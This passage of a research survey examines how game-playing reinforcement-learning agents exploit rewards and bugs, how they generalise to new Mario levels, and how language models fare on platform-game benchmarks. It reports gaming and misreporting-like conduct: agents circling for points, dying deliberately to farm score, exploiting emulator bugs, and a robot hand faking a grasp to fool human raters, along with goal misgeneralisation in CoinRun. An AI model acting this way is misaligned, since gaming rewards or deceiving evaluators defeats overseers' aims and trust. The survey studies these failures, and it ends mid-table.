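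OpenAI suggested other remedies. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes, and even a little of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, but OpenAI noted that this inference could go wrong too. If driving off the road carries little penalty in every training game, the agent may treat it as harmless in a setting where it isn't.

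Agents can also exploit rewards based on human ratings. In a case retold by Krakovna and colleagues, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like a grasp.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes milder cases in agents trained on eight Atari games. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where new enemies appear and collected points for killing them. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship, a target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, every time it appeared. The researchers think that agents favoured such large prizes, sometimes over the main aim of the game, because training used the real scores. Counting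 every gain as +1, as Mnih and colleagues did, removes the extra reward for large prizes.

A proxy can also omit the goal. Murphy's orderings track only numbers that rise, but the player wins in The Karate Kid by lowering the opponent's health, so the program had no measure of the damage it did to opponents. It used up its most powerful kicks on weak opponents and sometimes punched when nobody was near.

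### Bugs in the game or the emulator

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found their most striking exploit in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour and advances to the next round when all of them are done. They rewarded the agent with the game's score and trained it with an evolution strategy. This method makes 798 copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, lets each play one episode, and averages the 50 that score best to get the next network. It uses only the total score of each episode and doesn't calculate how to improve individual actions.

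One agent completed the first round and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second round, but the platforms began to blink and the score shot up to nearly a million before the episode reached its time limit. The researchers discovered this by watching the agent play and could not explain it.

The exploit worked only sometimes. The trained network always chose the action it rated highest, but each test began with a random wait of up to 30 steps, and the agent scored low in 22 of 30 tests. If the other eight each scored a little under a million, the average would be roughly 260,000, which matches the 263,242 that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report for the best of their three training runs on this game. Few if any of the tests can have scored close to that average. Someone who watched five tests would have had a 21% chance of never seeing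 the exploit.

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the announcement of a competition on Sonic the Hedgehog games, shows an agent trained with PPO that slips through the walls of a level to get further right and score more. Like Super Mario Bros, Sonic is about running to the right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the reward, which was meant to get agents to find their way through each level. The agent earns up to 9,000 points in proportion to its distance from the start, plus a bonus for finishing that starts at 1,000 and falls to zero over about five minutes.

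The layout of the levels may explain why agents exploit gaps in the walls. Sonic often has to run left to get round an obstacle. In one stretch that Nichol and colleagues map, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to where new ground begins. With their discount factor of 0.99 and fifteen decisions a second, a reward that far away keeps only 1% to 5% of its value, whereas going through a gap in the wall earns a reward immediately. The researchers changed the reward during training so that running left was not penalized, as dgriff777 did for Mario, but they note that it still didn't indicate when to turn back.

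Agents have found several exploits in Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game Go-Explore is best known for. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game that scored 71,500 points. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts scored as well as the recording had from there. The reward was the game's score. The finished agent scored 74,500, partly by collecting more diamonds. About four and a half minutes into its game, it picked up a key that had reappeared after enough time had passed, and took a different route from the recording.

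Early accounts of the result described this as a flaw in the emulator, but Salimans and Chen describe it in their paper as a feature of the game that they hadn't known about. Whether it counts as a bug depends on what the game's programmer intended, since the agent's play was the same either way.

A second, less doubtful case comes from *Go-Explore* (2019), which reports that the program discovered a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". The game normally moves the player on from the treasure room at the end of a level, but the bug lets the player stay and keep collecting treasure.

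Bugs can also penalize good play. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes a million, and the software that connects agents to Atari games treated this as a reward of −1 million. An agent trained on that reward would have earned the most by stopping just short of a million. Nobody had noticed the bug because no earlier agent had scored close to a million. The researchers patched the software, and their algorithm, Go-Explore, then beat the human record of 1.2 million.

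Burda and colleagues had two curiosity-driven agents play Pong against each other, with no points for winning. The rallies grew so long that the emulator failed and the colours on the screen changed drastically, after which the agents could no longer play. The agents gained nothing from causing this fault.

### What happens after a death

Some exploits depend on what the agent loses when it dies and where it restarts, and they can occur without a bug or a badly chosen score.

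*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had seen in Road Runner, a game in which the player flees from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on level 1, and the game makes it repeat part of the level. Level 2 takes a long time to learn, so the agent scores more by replaying that part of level 1 than by going on. The designer wanted the agent to advance through the game, but the game awards the same points when the agent replays a section. The three-life version of Mario has the same weakness.

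Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on level 1 of Road Runner. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves, and a second network learned to do the blocking. This worked until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to go along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocking network did not detect the danger in that position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the network's training examples and trained it again. Deaths became twenty times rarer but did not stop.

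Agents playing Q\*bert learned a similar trick. When an enemy was right beside it, one agent jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one just lost, so the agent could keep repeating the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each episode continue through several lives so that agents could learn strategies that span them. Ending the episode at the first death would have prevented this loop, but also any worthwhile strategy that sacrifices a life.

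Go-Explore's agent sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or to return more quickly to the entrance of a room. *First return, then explore* attributes this to the lack of a penalty for losing a life. The habit hurt the agent because the Atari software has a bug, absent from the original game, that stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level. The agent often arrived at the treasure room with no lives to spare and could go no further. Murphy's program also wasted lives early in Bubble Bobble, because dying was a quick way to get back to the corner where its character reappears.

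The program that paused Tetris, by contrast, used no bug. Pausing kept the episode from ending. A fixed limit on game length would end the episode anyway, but a paused game might still outscore a lost one unless pausing carried a penalty.

### Whether using a bug is a failure

Krakovna and colleagues give both sides of this dispute. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know which algorithm can find a high score. For that purpose, a loophole is as good as any other solution, and finding one is a sign of a strong algorithm. The key in Montezuma's Revenge supports this view. The agent saw only the screen and the score, neither of which showed what the programmer had intended, and the agent's designers had to work out afterwards whether the key's reappearance was a bug.

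However, people usually train an agent because they want a particular result. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a bug prevents that result, the underlying fault is the designer's false assumption about how the world works, which may never have been stated. For example, the designer of a system that directs traffic might assume that the road network's software has no security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one. Removing bugs from a game doesn't correct such assumptions in other systems.

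Exploits can also make comparisons between algorithms misleading. After the longer of two training periods, the evolution strategy's best run averaged 263,242 points on Q\*bert, compared with 12,775 for the rival method's best run. This twentyfold difference mostly reflects how often one network set off the blinking platforms, so it is weak evidence of which method is better at learning to play.

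The cases differ in whether the agent used a bug and, separately, in whether it did what the designer wanted.

| Behaviour | Used a bug | Served the designer's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mario stomps on an enemy above him | yes | yes |
| Sonic passes through walls | yes | yes for distance, no for learning the route |
| Q\*bert agent makes the platforms blink | yes | only if the aim was points |
| Montezuma agent takes the second key | probably not | yes |
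| Boat circles in the lagoon | no | no |
| Road Runner agent dies to repeat level 1 | no | no |

The stomp is hard to call a failure because it got Mario further, as Murphy wanted, while the boat's behavior is hard to call a success even though it broke no rule of the game. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is an agent flipping over a block it should have stacked, and at the other is the celebrated Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. A designer who could state the aim completely could sort them, but the reward had already failed to capture the whole aim.

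### What a collection of cases can show

The CoastRunners case shows that an agent can outscore people at a racing game without finishing races. It also shows how the failure works, so a designer can look for the same pattern in other games, such as prizes that reappear or deaths that carry no penalty.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents find exploits. DeepMind's 60 examples came from older lists and other researchers' contributions, and there is no count of the agents that trained without incident. People are more likely to report an exploit if it is funny or strange, so the lists are a poor guide to what usually happens in training. The lists also omit exploits that nobody noticed. The blinking platforms exploit was easy to notice because it produced an absurd score, but one that raised a score by 5% would probably be mistaken for skill.

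The original reports seldom give enough data to estimate how often training produces an exploit. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it trained the boat-racing agent. Salimans and Chen trained their agent once, because training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and they say they couldn't measure how consistent the method was. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their main setting three times on each game, and one of the three Q\*bert runs had the enormous average score. One run in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, and the result applies to only one game and one way of training.

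The Sonic competition might have provided better numbers, since many teams worked on the same reward. The organisers of OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) report that the best entries were general learning methods rather than tricks made for the competition, which they take as a sign that "one can't cheat through this problem". This is evidence about how the teams built their entries, but a general method like PPO had already produced the agent that went through walls, and the organisers don't report how many of the winning agents did the same.

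The cases give some support to another claim by Krakovna and colleagues, that a better algorithm can make a small fault in the reward matter more. The million-point fault in Montezuma's Revenge was harmless until an agent could score a million points. In Q\*bert, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points after the shorter training period, and the huge average appeared only after the longer one. But Murphy's Mario got off the coin ledge once the program had a better measure of progress, although the search and the bugs in the game were the same.

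## How agents do on levels they were not trained on

An agent that finishes level 1-1 every time may have learned to play the game or only to complete that level, and more attempts at 1-1 can't show which. The Stanford agent that beat 1-1 never finished 1-2, while curiosity-driven agents carried some skill over to new levels. However, one or two test levels are too few to tell whether an agent has a general weakness or just fails at one difficult pit. Researchers therefore train agents on many levels and reserve others for testing.

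### Earlier tests on new levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun, with levels generated by a program, to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen. The agent sees the screen, starts at the left and is rewarded only for touching a coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator.

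The agents overfitted: they did better on their training levels than on new ones. The gap was large with fewer than about 4,000 training levels and remained even with 16,000. Agents did best on new levels when every training episode used a new level. Deeper networks also helped, as did standard methods for reducing overfitting in image recognition, such as randomly altering the picture.

OpenAI's 2018 contest on Sonic the Hedgehog measured how quickly an agent learned a new level, with whatever help its earlier training gave. Entrants trained agents on known Sonic levels, and the organisers scored the agents on levels made for the contest. Each agent could practise on a test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, and its score was the average over that practice.

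The contest's winning entry averaged 4,692 points out of a possible 10,000. In the benchmark that Nichol and colleagues published before the contest, PPO averaged about 1,500 points when it trained from scratch on the test levels and about 3,100 when it first trained on other Sonic levels. People averaged about 7,400.

### From 100 to 50,000 Mario levels

Arimura and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on Mario. They trained PPO agents on fixed pools of 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 levels, then tested them on 1,000 others that they had not practiced on. A level generator, itself trained by reinforcement learning, produced all the levels. Every agent had the same network and the same total number of training steps, so an agent with 50,000 levels got more variety but only one five-hundredth as much practice on each level as an agent with 100.

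They trained three kinds of agent, which differed only in their rewards:

runner: r = ΔS + 5W

collector: r = ΔS + 5W + 2.5 (ΔC + ΔM + ΔF)

killer: r = ΔS + 5W + 2.5 ΔK

ΔS counts the checkpoints, spaced 16 tiles apart, that Mario reaches for the first time at that step. W is 1 if he wins and 0 otherwise. ΔC, ΔM and ΔF count newly collected coins, mushrooms and fire flowers, and ΔK counts kills. If Mario reaches a new checkpoint and picks up three coins in the same step, the runner earns 1 point and the collector earns 8.5.

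Each checkpoint pays only once and turning back costs nothing, so the collector can return for a coin it has missed.

Rewards for kills need a further restriction because enemies can reappear. Two kills earn as much reward as winning, so an agent could wait where enemies arrive and collect points until time ran out, much as one Atari agent did in Alien. Arimura and colleagues cap the number of rewarded kills in each 16-tile segment, so an agent that reaches the cap has to move on to earn more.

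The table gives the share of test levels that each agent won.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

Arimura and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training levels multiplies the odds of winning by 3.70 for the runner, 2.83 for the killer and 4.34 for the collector. These are averages, and the gains were very uneven. The runner's odds rose more than eightfold between 100 and 1,000 levels, doubled by 10,000, and then hardly changed. Beyond that point, something other than a shortage of training levels seems to limit the runner.

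The killer agent did worse when trained on 50,000 levels than on 10,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is risky and takes more practice to learn, while the larger pool gave the agent a fifth as many visits to each level. This explanation is plausible, and training the agent for longer on the 50,000 levels would test it.

### What counts as a win

For these percentages, Arimura and colleagues counted a level as won if an agent succeeded in any of ten attempts, with some randomness in its choice of actions.

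If the best collector had the same chance *p* of finishing any level on any attempt, its chance of finishing a level at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.855 gives a *p* of about 17.6%. If it instead finished 85.5% of the levels every time and the rest never, its success rate on a single attempt would be 85.5%. The real rate must lie between these figures. For the best runner, the same calculation gives a range from about 10% to 65%.

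The ranges overlap so much that the ranking could be different for single attempts. Scoring by the best of ten favours an agent whose attempts vary, because the best of ten nearly identical attempts is little better than any one of them. This score is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can finish a level at all, but a much weaker guide to whether it will finish on its next attempt.

### Why coins might help an agent finish

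The collector and the killer both won more levels than the runner at every pool size. All eight comparisons went the same way, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The collector won more even though its reward seems less suited to finishing levels. It gets half as much reward for a coin as for a win, and every test level has more than ten coins, so most of the reward available to it may have nothing to do with reaching the flag.

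Arimura and colleagues don't explain the result, so the following explanations are conjecture.

One possible explanation is that the runner gets too little feedback. It earns nothing between checkpoints, while the other agents also get feedback from coins and enemies. Ponnock and Ho credited a similar effect when they added rewarding blocks to their bare level. Collecting coins may also teach control, since an agent that can aim a jump at a coin can probably aim one at the far side of a pit.

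The extra rewards also increase what an agent loses by dying. None of the three formulas penalizes dying, so an agent that dies loses only the reward it would have earned later. A runner with six checkpoints and the win still ahead would lose 11 points. A collector with eight coins ahead as well would lose 31, so it may learn to play more carefully. The collector's episodes were 187 steps longer than the runner's on average, but this difference is hard to interpret because an agent that dies early also has short episodes.

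The test may favour the agents that collect coins and kill enemies. Arimura and colleagues kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, and these agents met plenty of both in training. Their detours may also make their ten attempts vary more, which helps because only the best attempt counts.

An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by training an agent with coin rewards and then removing those rewards. If the agent kept winning, it would have learned a skill from the coin rewards. If its performance fell back to the runner's, the continuing incentive would matter more. Counting single attempts would show how much the scoring rule contributes.

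### What the agents saw and how varied the levels were

Arimura and colleagues say that their agents "act directly from observations", but they don't say whether an observation is a picture or a grid of tiles. The Mario AI framework, the remake of the game that they used, can supply a grid of codes for the terrain and enemies around Mario. An agent given this grid doesn't have to learn what a Goomba looks like or cope with a change of colour. Unless we know which kind of observation the agents received, we can't compare the 85.5% with results from agents that play from the screen.

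The agents won on test levels they had never seen, so they must have learned something that works on many layouts rather than memorised a sequence of button presses for each level.

Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring how diverse the levels were. If the generator keeps rearranging the same few patterns, 50,000 levels may contain little more variety than 5,000, which could be why the runner stopped improving. The training and test levels also come from the same generator, so an agent could do well on all of them and still fail on Nintendo's own levels, which include underwater stretches and looping castles.

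The researchers report no win rates on the training levels either, so we can't compare the agent's performance on training levels and new ones, as Cobbe and colleagues did in CoinRun. The agent trained on 100 levels may have mastered them without learning anything that helps on new levels, or it may have played badly on all of them.

### How seldom the agents did what people do

The agents won on new levels but rarely chose the same actions as human players. Arimura and colleagues took 95 recordings of human play held out from training and checked, moment by moment, whether the agent's most likely action matched the person's. The runner's action matched 1.6% of the time, the killer's 0.7% and the collector's 2.1%.

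These low figures suggest a consistent difference in habits. If a match requires the same combination of buttons, an agent that always holds the run button won't match a person who is walking, even when both are heading right. The agents' overall mix of actions also differed widely from the human mix, which fits this explanation. Arimura and colleagues warn that exact matching gives no credit for a different but equally sensible action.

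They then trained the agents further with an added reward for looking human. A second network estimates the probability *D* that an action came from a person, and the agent earns

log D − log(1 − D)

The score is 0 when the network can't tell whether the action was human, about 2.2 when it is 90% sure that it was, and −2.2 when it is 90% sure that it was not. Agreement with people rose to 38.7% for the runner and 39.3% for the collector, but only to 19.2% for the killer. Agents that learned from imitation alone agreed with people slightly more often on average, but they were less competent and their playing styles were less distinct.

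### Language models as Mario players

Researchers have also tested general language models on Super Mario Bros without training them on the game. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which covers six games, measured how far the models got. Random play averaged 987, presumably in pixels, which would be nearly a third of a typical level. GPT-4o, working from screenshots alone, averaged 1,028 over three runs. GPT-4.1 averaged 1,991.

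The benchmark also supplies a harness, the software around a model that controls its input, its memory and how its answers become button presses. In Mario, the harness uses another model, o3, to describe the screen in words and write down lessons from earlier moves. With the harness, GPT-4o's average doubled to 2,047, and o3 went from 1,955 to 3,445, though on a single run each way. But four of the ten models tested both ways got less far with the harness. GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 with a standard deviation of 1,778, so its three runs must have varied widely. The statistical tests in *lmgame-Bench* confirm an improvement from the harness on the other five games, but not on Mario.

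*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler version of the game. Mario always runs right. The model reads the positions of obstacles and enemies as text and chooses only how high he jumps. The score is the percentage of the distance to the flag that Mario covers. Human novices scored 100, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.0. GPT-5 scored 31.6, no better than the 31.8 of Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller and generally weaker model.

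All five models that Park and colleagues tested scored lower with only screenshots than with text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.5 with screenshots alone and 40.9 with both. They also trained two small Llama models on recordings of stronger models playing ten games other than Mario. Both then did better on Mario, but the gains of 8.0 and 2.6 points were smaller than the typical variation between attempts.

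In these tests the game pauses while the model chooses an action. The harness can also remove other difficulties. In *Odysseus* (2026), which trains a model to play Super Mario Land from the screen, the game advances 15 frames after an action that includes a jump and 5 after any other, so one decision to jump holds the button for a quarter of a second.

### What happens when the game doesn't wait

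In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same Mario levels with the game paused during each reply and with it running. They scored the furthest point reached as a percentage of 3,200 pixels. GPT-6.1-sol scored 48.2 with the game paused, the best result in this comparison. With the game running, it scored 6.2, or about 200 pixels.

Its typical reply took 25 seconds. The live game ran at only ten frames a second, compared with about sixty on the original console, but about 250 frames still passed during each reply, while Mario kept following the last command. Doubling the game's speed barely changed the score, presumably because Mario was already running into the first serious obstacle before the next command arrived.

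Jev, a model that picks from a list of allowed actions instead of writing out an answer, typically replied in one second. It scored 29.3 with the game paused and 21.8 with it running. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev when the game was paused but much worse when it was running. Both models read a text description taken from the game's memory, so these results don't test how well they can interpret the screen.

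Pan and colleagues then tried using the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, to write instructions for the fast one, Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures on ten Mario tasks, tried alternatives from saved positions and wrote instructions based on what it found. One was to release the jump button before jumping again, which addresses the same mechanic that kept Folkers's agents stuck at pipes. On ten held-out tasks, the instructions raised Jev's score from 21.8 to 25.0. A second round of instructions lowered its score on ten separate validation tasks, so the researchers discarded them.

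The 3-point gain is small compared with the differences between levels. With its original instructions, Jev scored 31.2 on the validation tasks and 21.8 on the test tasks, so choosing ten different levels could change the score by more than the teaching did.

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the delay in another way. Its harness lets the model write a short program, in effect a small policy, that reads the screen and presses keys on its own about every 0.4 seconds until it needs the model again. In one shooting game, the program found the ship and the nearby bullets by their colours and steered the ship away from the bullets.

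On 120 browser games with the clock running, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 68.6% of episodes with this harness and 38.3% with one that allowed a single action per reply. With the clock paused, the figures were 73.1% and 56.1%. The 30-point difference with the clock running shows that a score depends on the harness as well as the model. An episode can include many restarts, so a success may follow several defeats, as in the best-of-ten test. Platform games are one of several kinds in the collection, so the benefit for Mario could be larger or smaller.

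Language models do much better when they can replay a level. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had models write out a complete list of button presses, run it, see how far it got and revise it, up to 200 times. Four models finished the first level of Super Mario Land this way without an example to start from. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest, at 2,835 frames. GPT-5.6-sol cut three frames from an expertly optimised 18,834-frame run through the whole of Super Mario Bros.

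This is impressive, but it is closer to Murphy's search program than to playing an unfamiliar level. The finished list works on one level and would be useless on another. The skill of improving such a list might carry over, but Mario's fame complicates the question, since the models' training data probably includes detailed accounts of its levels.

Two checks suggest that models don't succeed at platform games mainly through recall. Most models in *lmgame-Bench* were poor at putting shuffled pictures of level 1-1 in order, and those that did better were not consistently better players. Fujinuma and colleagues also used SuperTux, a much less documented platform game, and five of six models finished its first level from scratch. In role-playing games, however, the ranking of ten models on Pokémon barely predicted their ranking on Tuxemon, a similar but little-known game.

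## What trained agents rely on and pursue when the game is altered

To find out what an agent's success depends on, researchers change one thing in a familiar game, such as the timing of a button press or the position of the prize, and watch how the agent plays. New levels from the same generator are less useful for this because they resemble the levels the agent has practised on.

An agent can fail in two ways when the game is altered. It may lose its skill and run into the first pit, or it may still dodge every enemy but head for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second *goal misgeneralisation*. They think goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a capable agent can bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes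 accidents.

### Memorised button presses

An agent can do well at a game without using the screen. Atari games in the standard emulator always start in the same state and respond identically to the same button presses, so a sequence of presses that worked once will work every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes the Brute, a program that relies on this. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally adds a random action to find a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

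Machado and colleagues propose *sticky actions* as a test. In every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table shows average scores on three of their five games after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
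| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Space Invaders, the Brute scored twice as much as DQN in the normal game but less than a quarter as much with sticky actions. Each agent trained under the conditions in which it was scored, so the table compares ways of learning and doesn't show how a DQN agent trained in the normal game would do if sticky actions were then added. Hausknecht and Stone ran a test of that kind, which Machado and colleagues reproduce. An agent trained without randomness did much worse once they added a little, while one trained with randomness did worse in the unchanged game but handled disturbances better.

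Mario in an emulator is just as predictable. Sticky actions would make test runs differ without making the game much harder. When the agent changes its action, the new action starts a third of a frame late on average, and it misses all four frames of a decision only about once in 256 changes. At Mario's running speed, most jumps would still start close to the intended spot. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for these small shifts, but they add up if it only replays a fixed list of button presses.

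*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores in its tests, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still scored higher than DQN. Many researchers instead begin each test with a random wait, which is a weaker check because the game is fully predictable again once the wait is over.

### Reading the clock instead of the scene

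An agent may also look at the screen but rely on the wrong part of it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels with a reward for moving right, then tested them on 11 others. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with clouds and background textures.

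If a level always unfolds in the same way, an agent that has memorised it can tell when to jump from the on-screen timer alone. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, with all enemies and pits hidden along with the rest of the picture, and it still reached their training target of 5,000 points.

The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On the new levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, though modest. With the scoreboard hidden, the agents could still use another unreliable cue, the clouds.

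Mario's screen also shows a clock and a score. In the 84-by-84 picture that Feng and colleagues use, each digit is less than three pixels wide, so the clock may be hard to read. The clouds and hills are larger, and an agent trained on one level could use them as landmarks for its jumps.

The saliency maps alone would be weak evidence. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues checked their mapping method by adding bright pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's best action, then training networks to copy the expert. The maps clearly distinguished these networks from others whose extra pixels were random. But *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested explanations based on saliency maps by altering the games, for example by changing the displayed score, and concluded that a pattern in a map does not generally imply that the agent's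 behaviour depends on it. The retraining by Song and colleagues is better evidence because it changed what the agents could see.

One remedy is to use saliency maps during training. The agent in *Look where you look!* (2022) learns to predict its own saliency map as well as the value of its actions. Its maps mostly highlighted the important parts of the picture, while the other agents tested still seemed to depend partly on the background.

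### Easier games that agents fail

A lower score on an altered game may only mean that the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for changes that make Atari games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle, and earlier work had found that agents do this. They made the paddle stand still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which removes the cue without making the ball harder to return.

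Blüml and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one of 15 games, then tested them on the original and an altered version. People improved on 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes but not most changes to how the game works.

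The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so they are not a fair sample. Over a broader set of about 30 alterations to 17 games, IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert humans, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. The Pong result is convincing in itself, though, because the agents could return the ball only while a cue they didn't need was present.

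### Starting Mario one move from death

An agent that begins every episode at the start of level 1-1 may encounter only a narrow range of situations. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) introduces a way to place a Mario agent in dangerous situations.

1. A search program plays the level. When Mario dies, it goes back to the latest point with an untried action and continues from there until he reaches the flag. The presses that remain form a winning run.
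2. The program marks the points in the winning run where it had to go back. At these *boundary states*, Mario can still survive, but at least one available action leads to certain death. A Mario who is already falling into a pit is alive but lost, so the boundary state is near the edge of the pit.
3. The tester replays the winning run up to a boundary state, and the agent then takes over for 40 decisions.
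4. The agent fails the test if Mario dies within those 40 decisions. Each test is repeated ten times, and the result is the share of failures.

The search doesn't need access to the agent or a model of the game. If the game is partly random, the program repeats each action often enough to produce the rarer outcomes. For a 90% chance of producing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, it has to try the action 22 times.

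Tappler and colleagues tested agents based on the double DQN of Feng and colleagues. The dense reward gave up to 5 points per step for distance, and it deducted points for time and 25 points for dying. After 80,000 episodes, an agent that could only run right or jump right failed 10% of the tests. An agent with the longest list of actions, which included pressing up and down, failed about 38%. Further tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states found dangers that the basic tests had missed.

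The test may favour the agent with two actions. The search used the same two actions to find its winning run, so Mario reaches each boundary state much as he would under that agent's control. An agent that often walks may rarely reach the same pit at full speed.

The researchers also trained agents on a sparse reward of 10 points for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy. The penalty for dying was still 25 points. They expected these agents to play more safely because the penalty was now larger relative to the other rewards. After 20,000 episodes, however, the sparse-reward agents failed more often than dense-reward agents with the same amount of training in every comparison except the one between agents with the longest action list on the basic tests.

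This doesn't show that a relatively heavier death penalty makes agents reckless, because the sparse-reward agents also played worse in general. The discount factor of 0.9 is a likely reason they did. If the five segments are equally long and Mario covers 8 pixels per decision, each segment takes 77 decisions to cross, and the 10 points at its end are worth only about 0.003 at its start. Apart from enemies and power-ups, the agent had almost nothing to learn from until it was close to the end of a segment.

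Agents trained on level 1-2 were less safe than those trained on 1-1, and even the two-action agent died almost every time at several boundary states. Across the level 1-1 agents and tests, higher average reward tended to go with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7), so average reward is a rough guide to safety. However, it doesn't show where an agent nearly always dies. The tests count deaths and don't measure where a surviving agent is going.

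### The coin that moved

The only reward in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun is for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

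In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every level. More levels of that kind help an agent play unfamiliar layouts, but they can't teach it which of the two to pursue. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further.

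An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a displaced coin touched it more often than that, which means the coin had some influence on them.

The training reward was correct. It gave 10 points for the coin wherever the coin was, and on the altered levels it gave nothing to an agent that ran past. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent scores well on the stated reward, as the circling boat did. A designer can distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. A high score suggests a fault in the reward, while a low score from a clearly competent agent suggests goal misgeneralisation.

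Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in mazes. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

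They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it matches the real one throughout training and is easier to learn. A substitute can be easier because it depends on simpler visual features or because it comes up more often, as keys do. In most Mario levels, "go right" matches the real goal and is easier to learn.

### A flag halfway through the level

On level 1-1, an agent that runs right and an agent that heads for the flag behave the same way. Suppose a designer moves the flag to a ledge above the path, halfway through the level, with 1,500 pixels of ground beyond it. The agent jumps every pit and runs under the flag without stopping. Whether this is goal misgeneralisation depends on how the designer trained the agent.

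The table compares the discounted value of touching the flag immediately with that of continuing to run. It assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and 8 pixels per decision, and leaves out the clock.

| Training reward | Touching the flag | Running past | Diagnosis if the agent runs past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 680 | fault in the reward |
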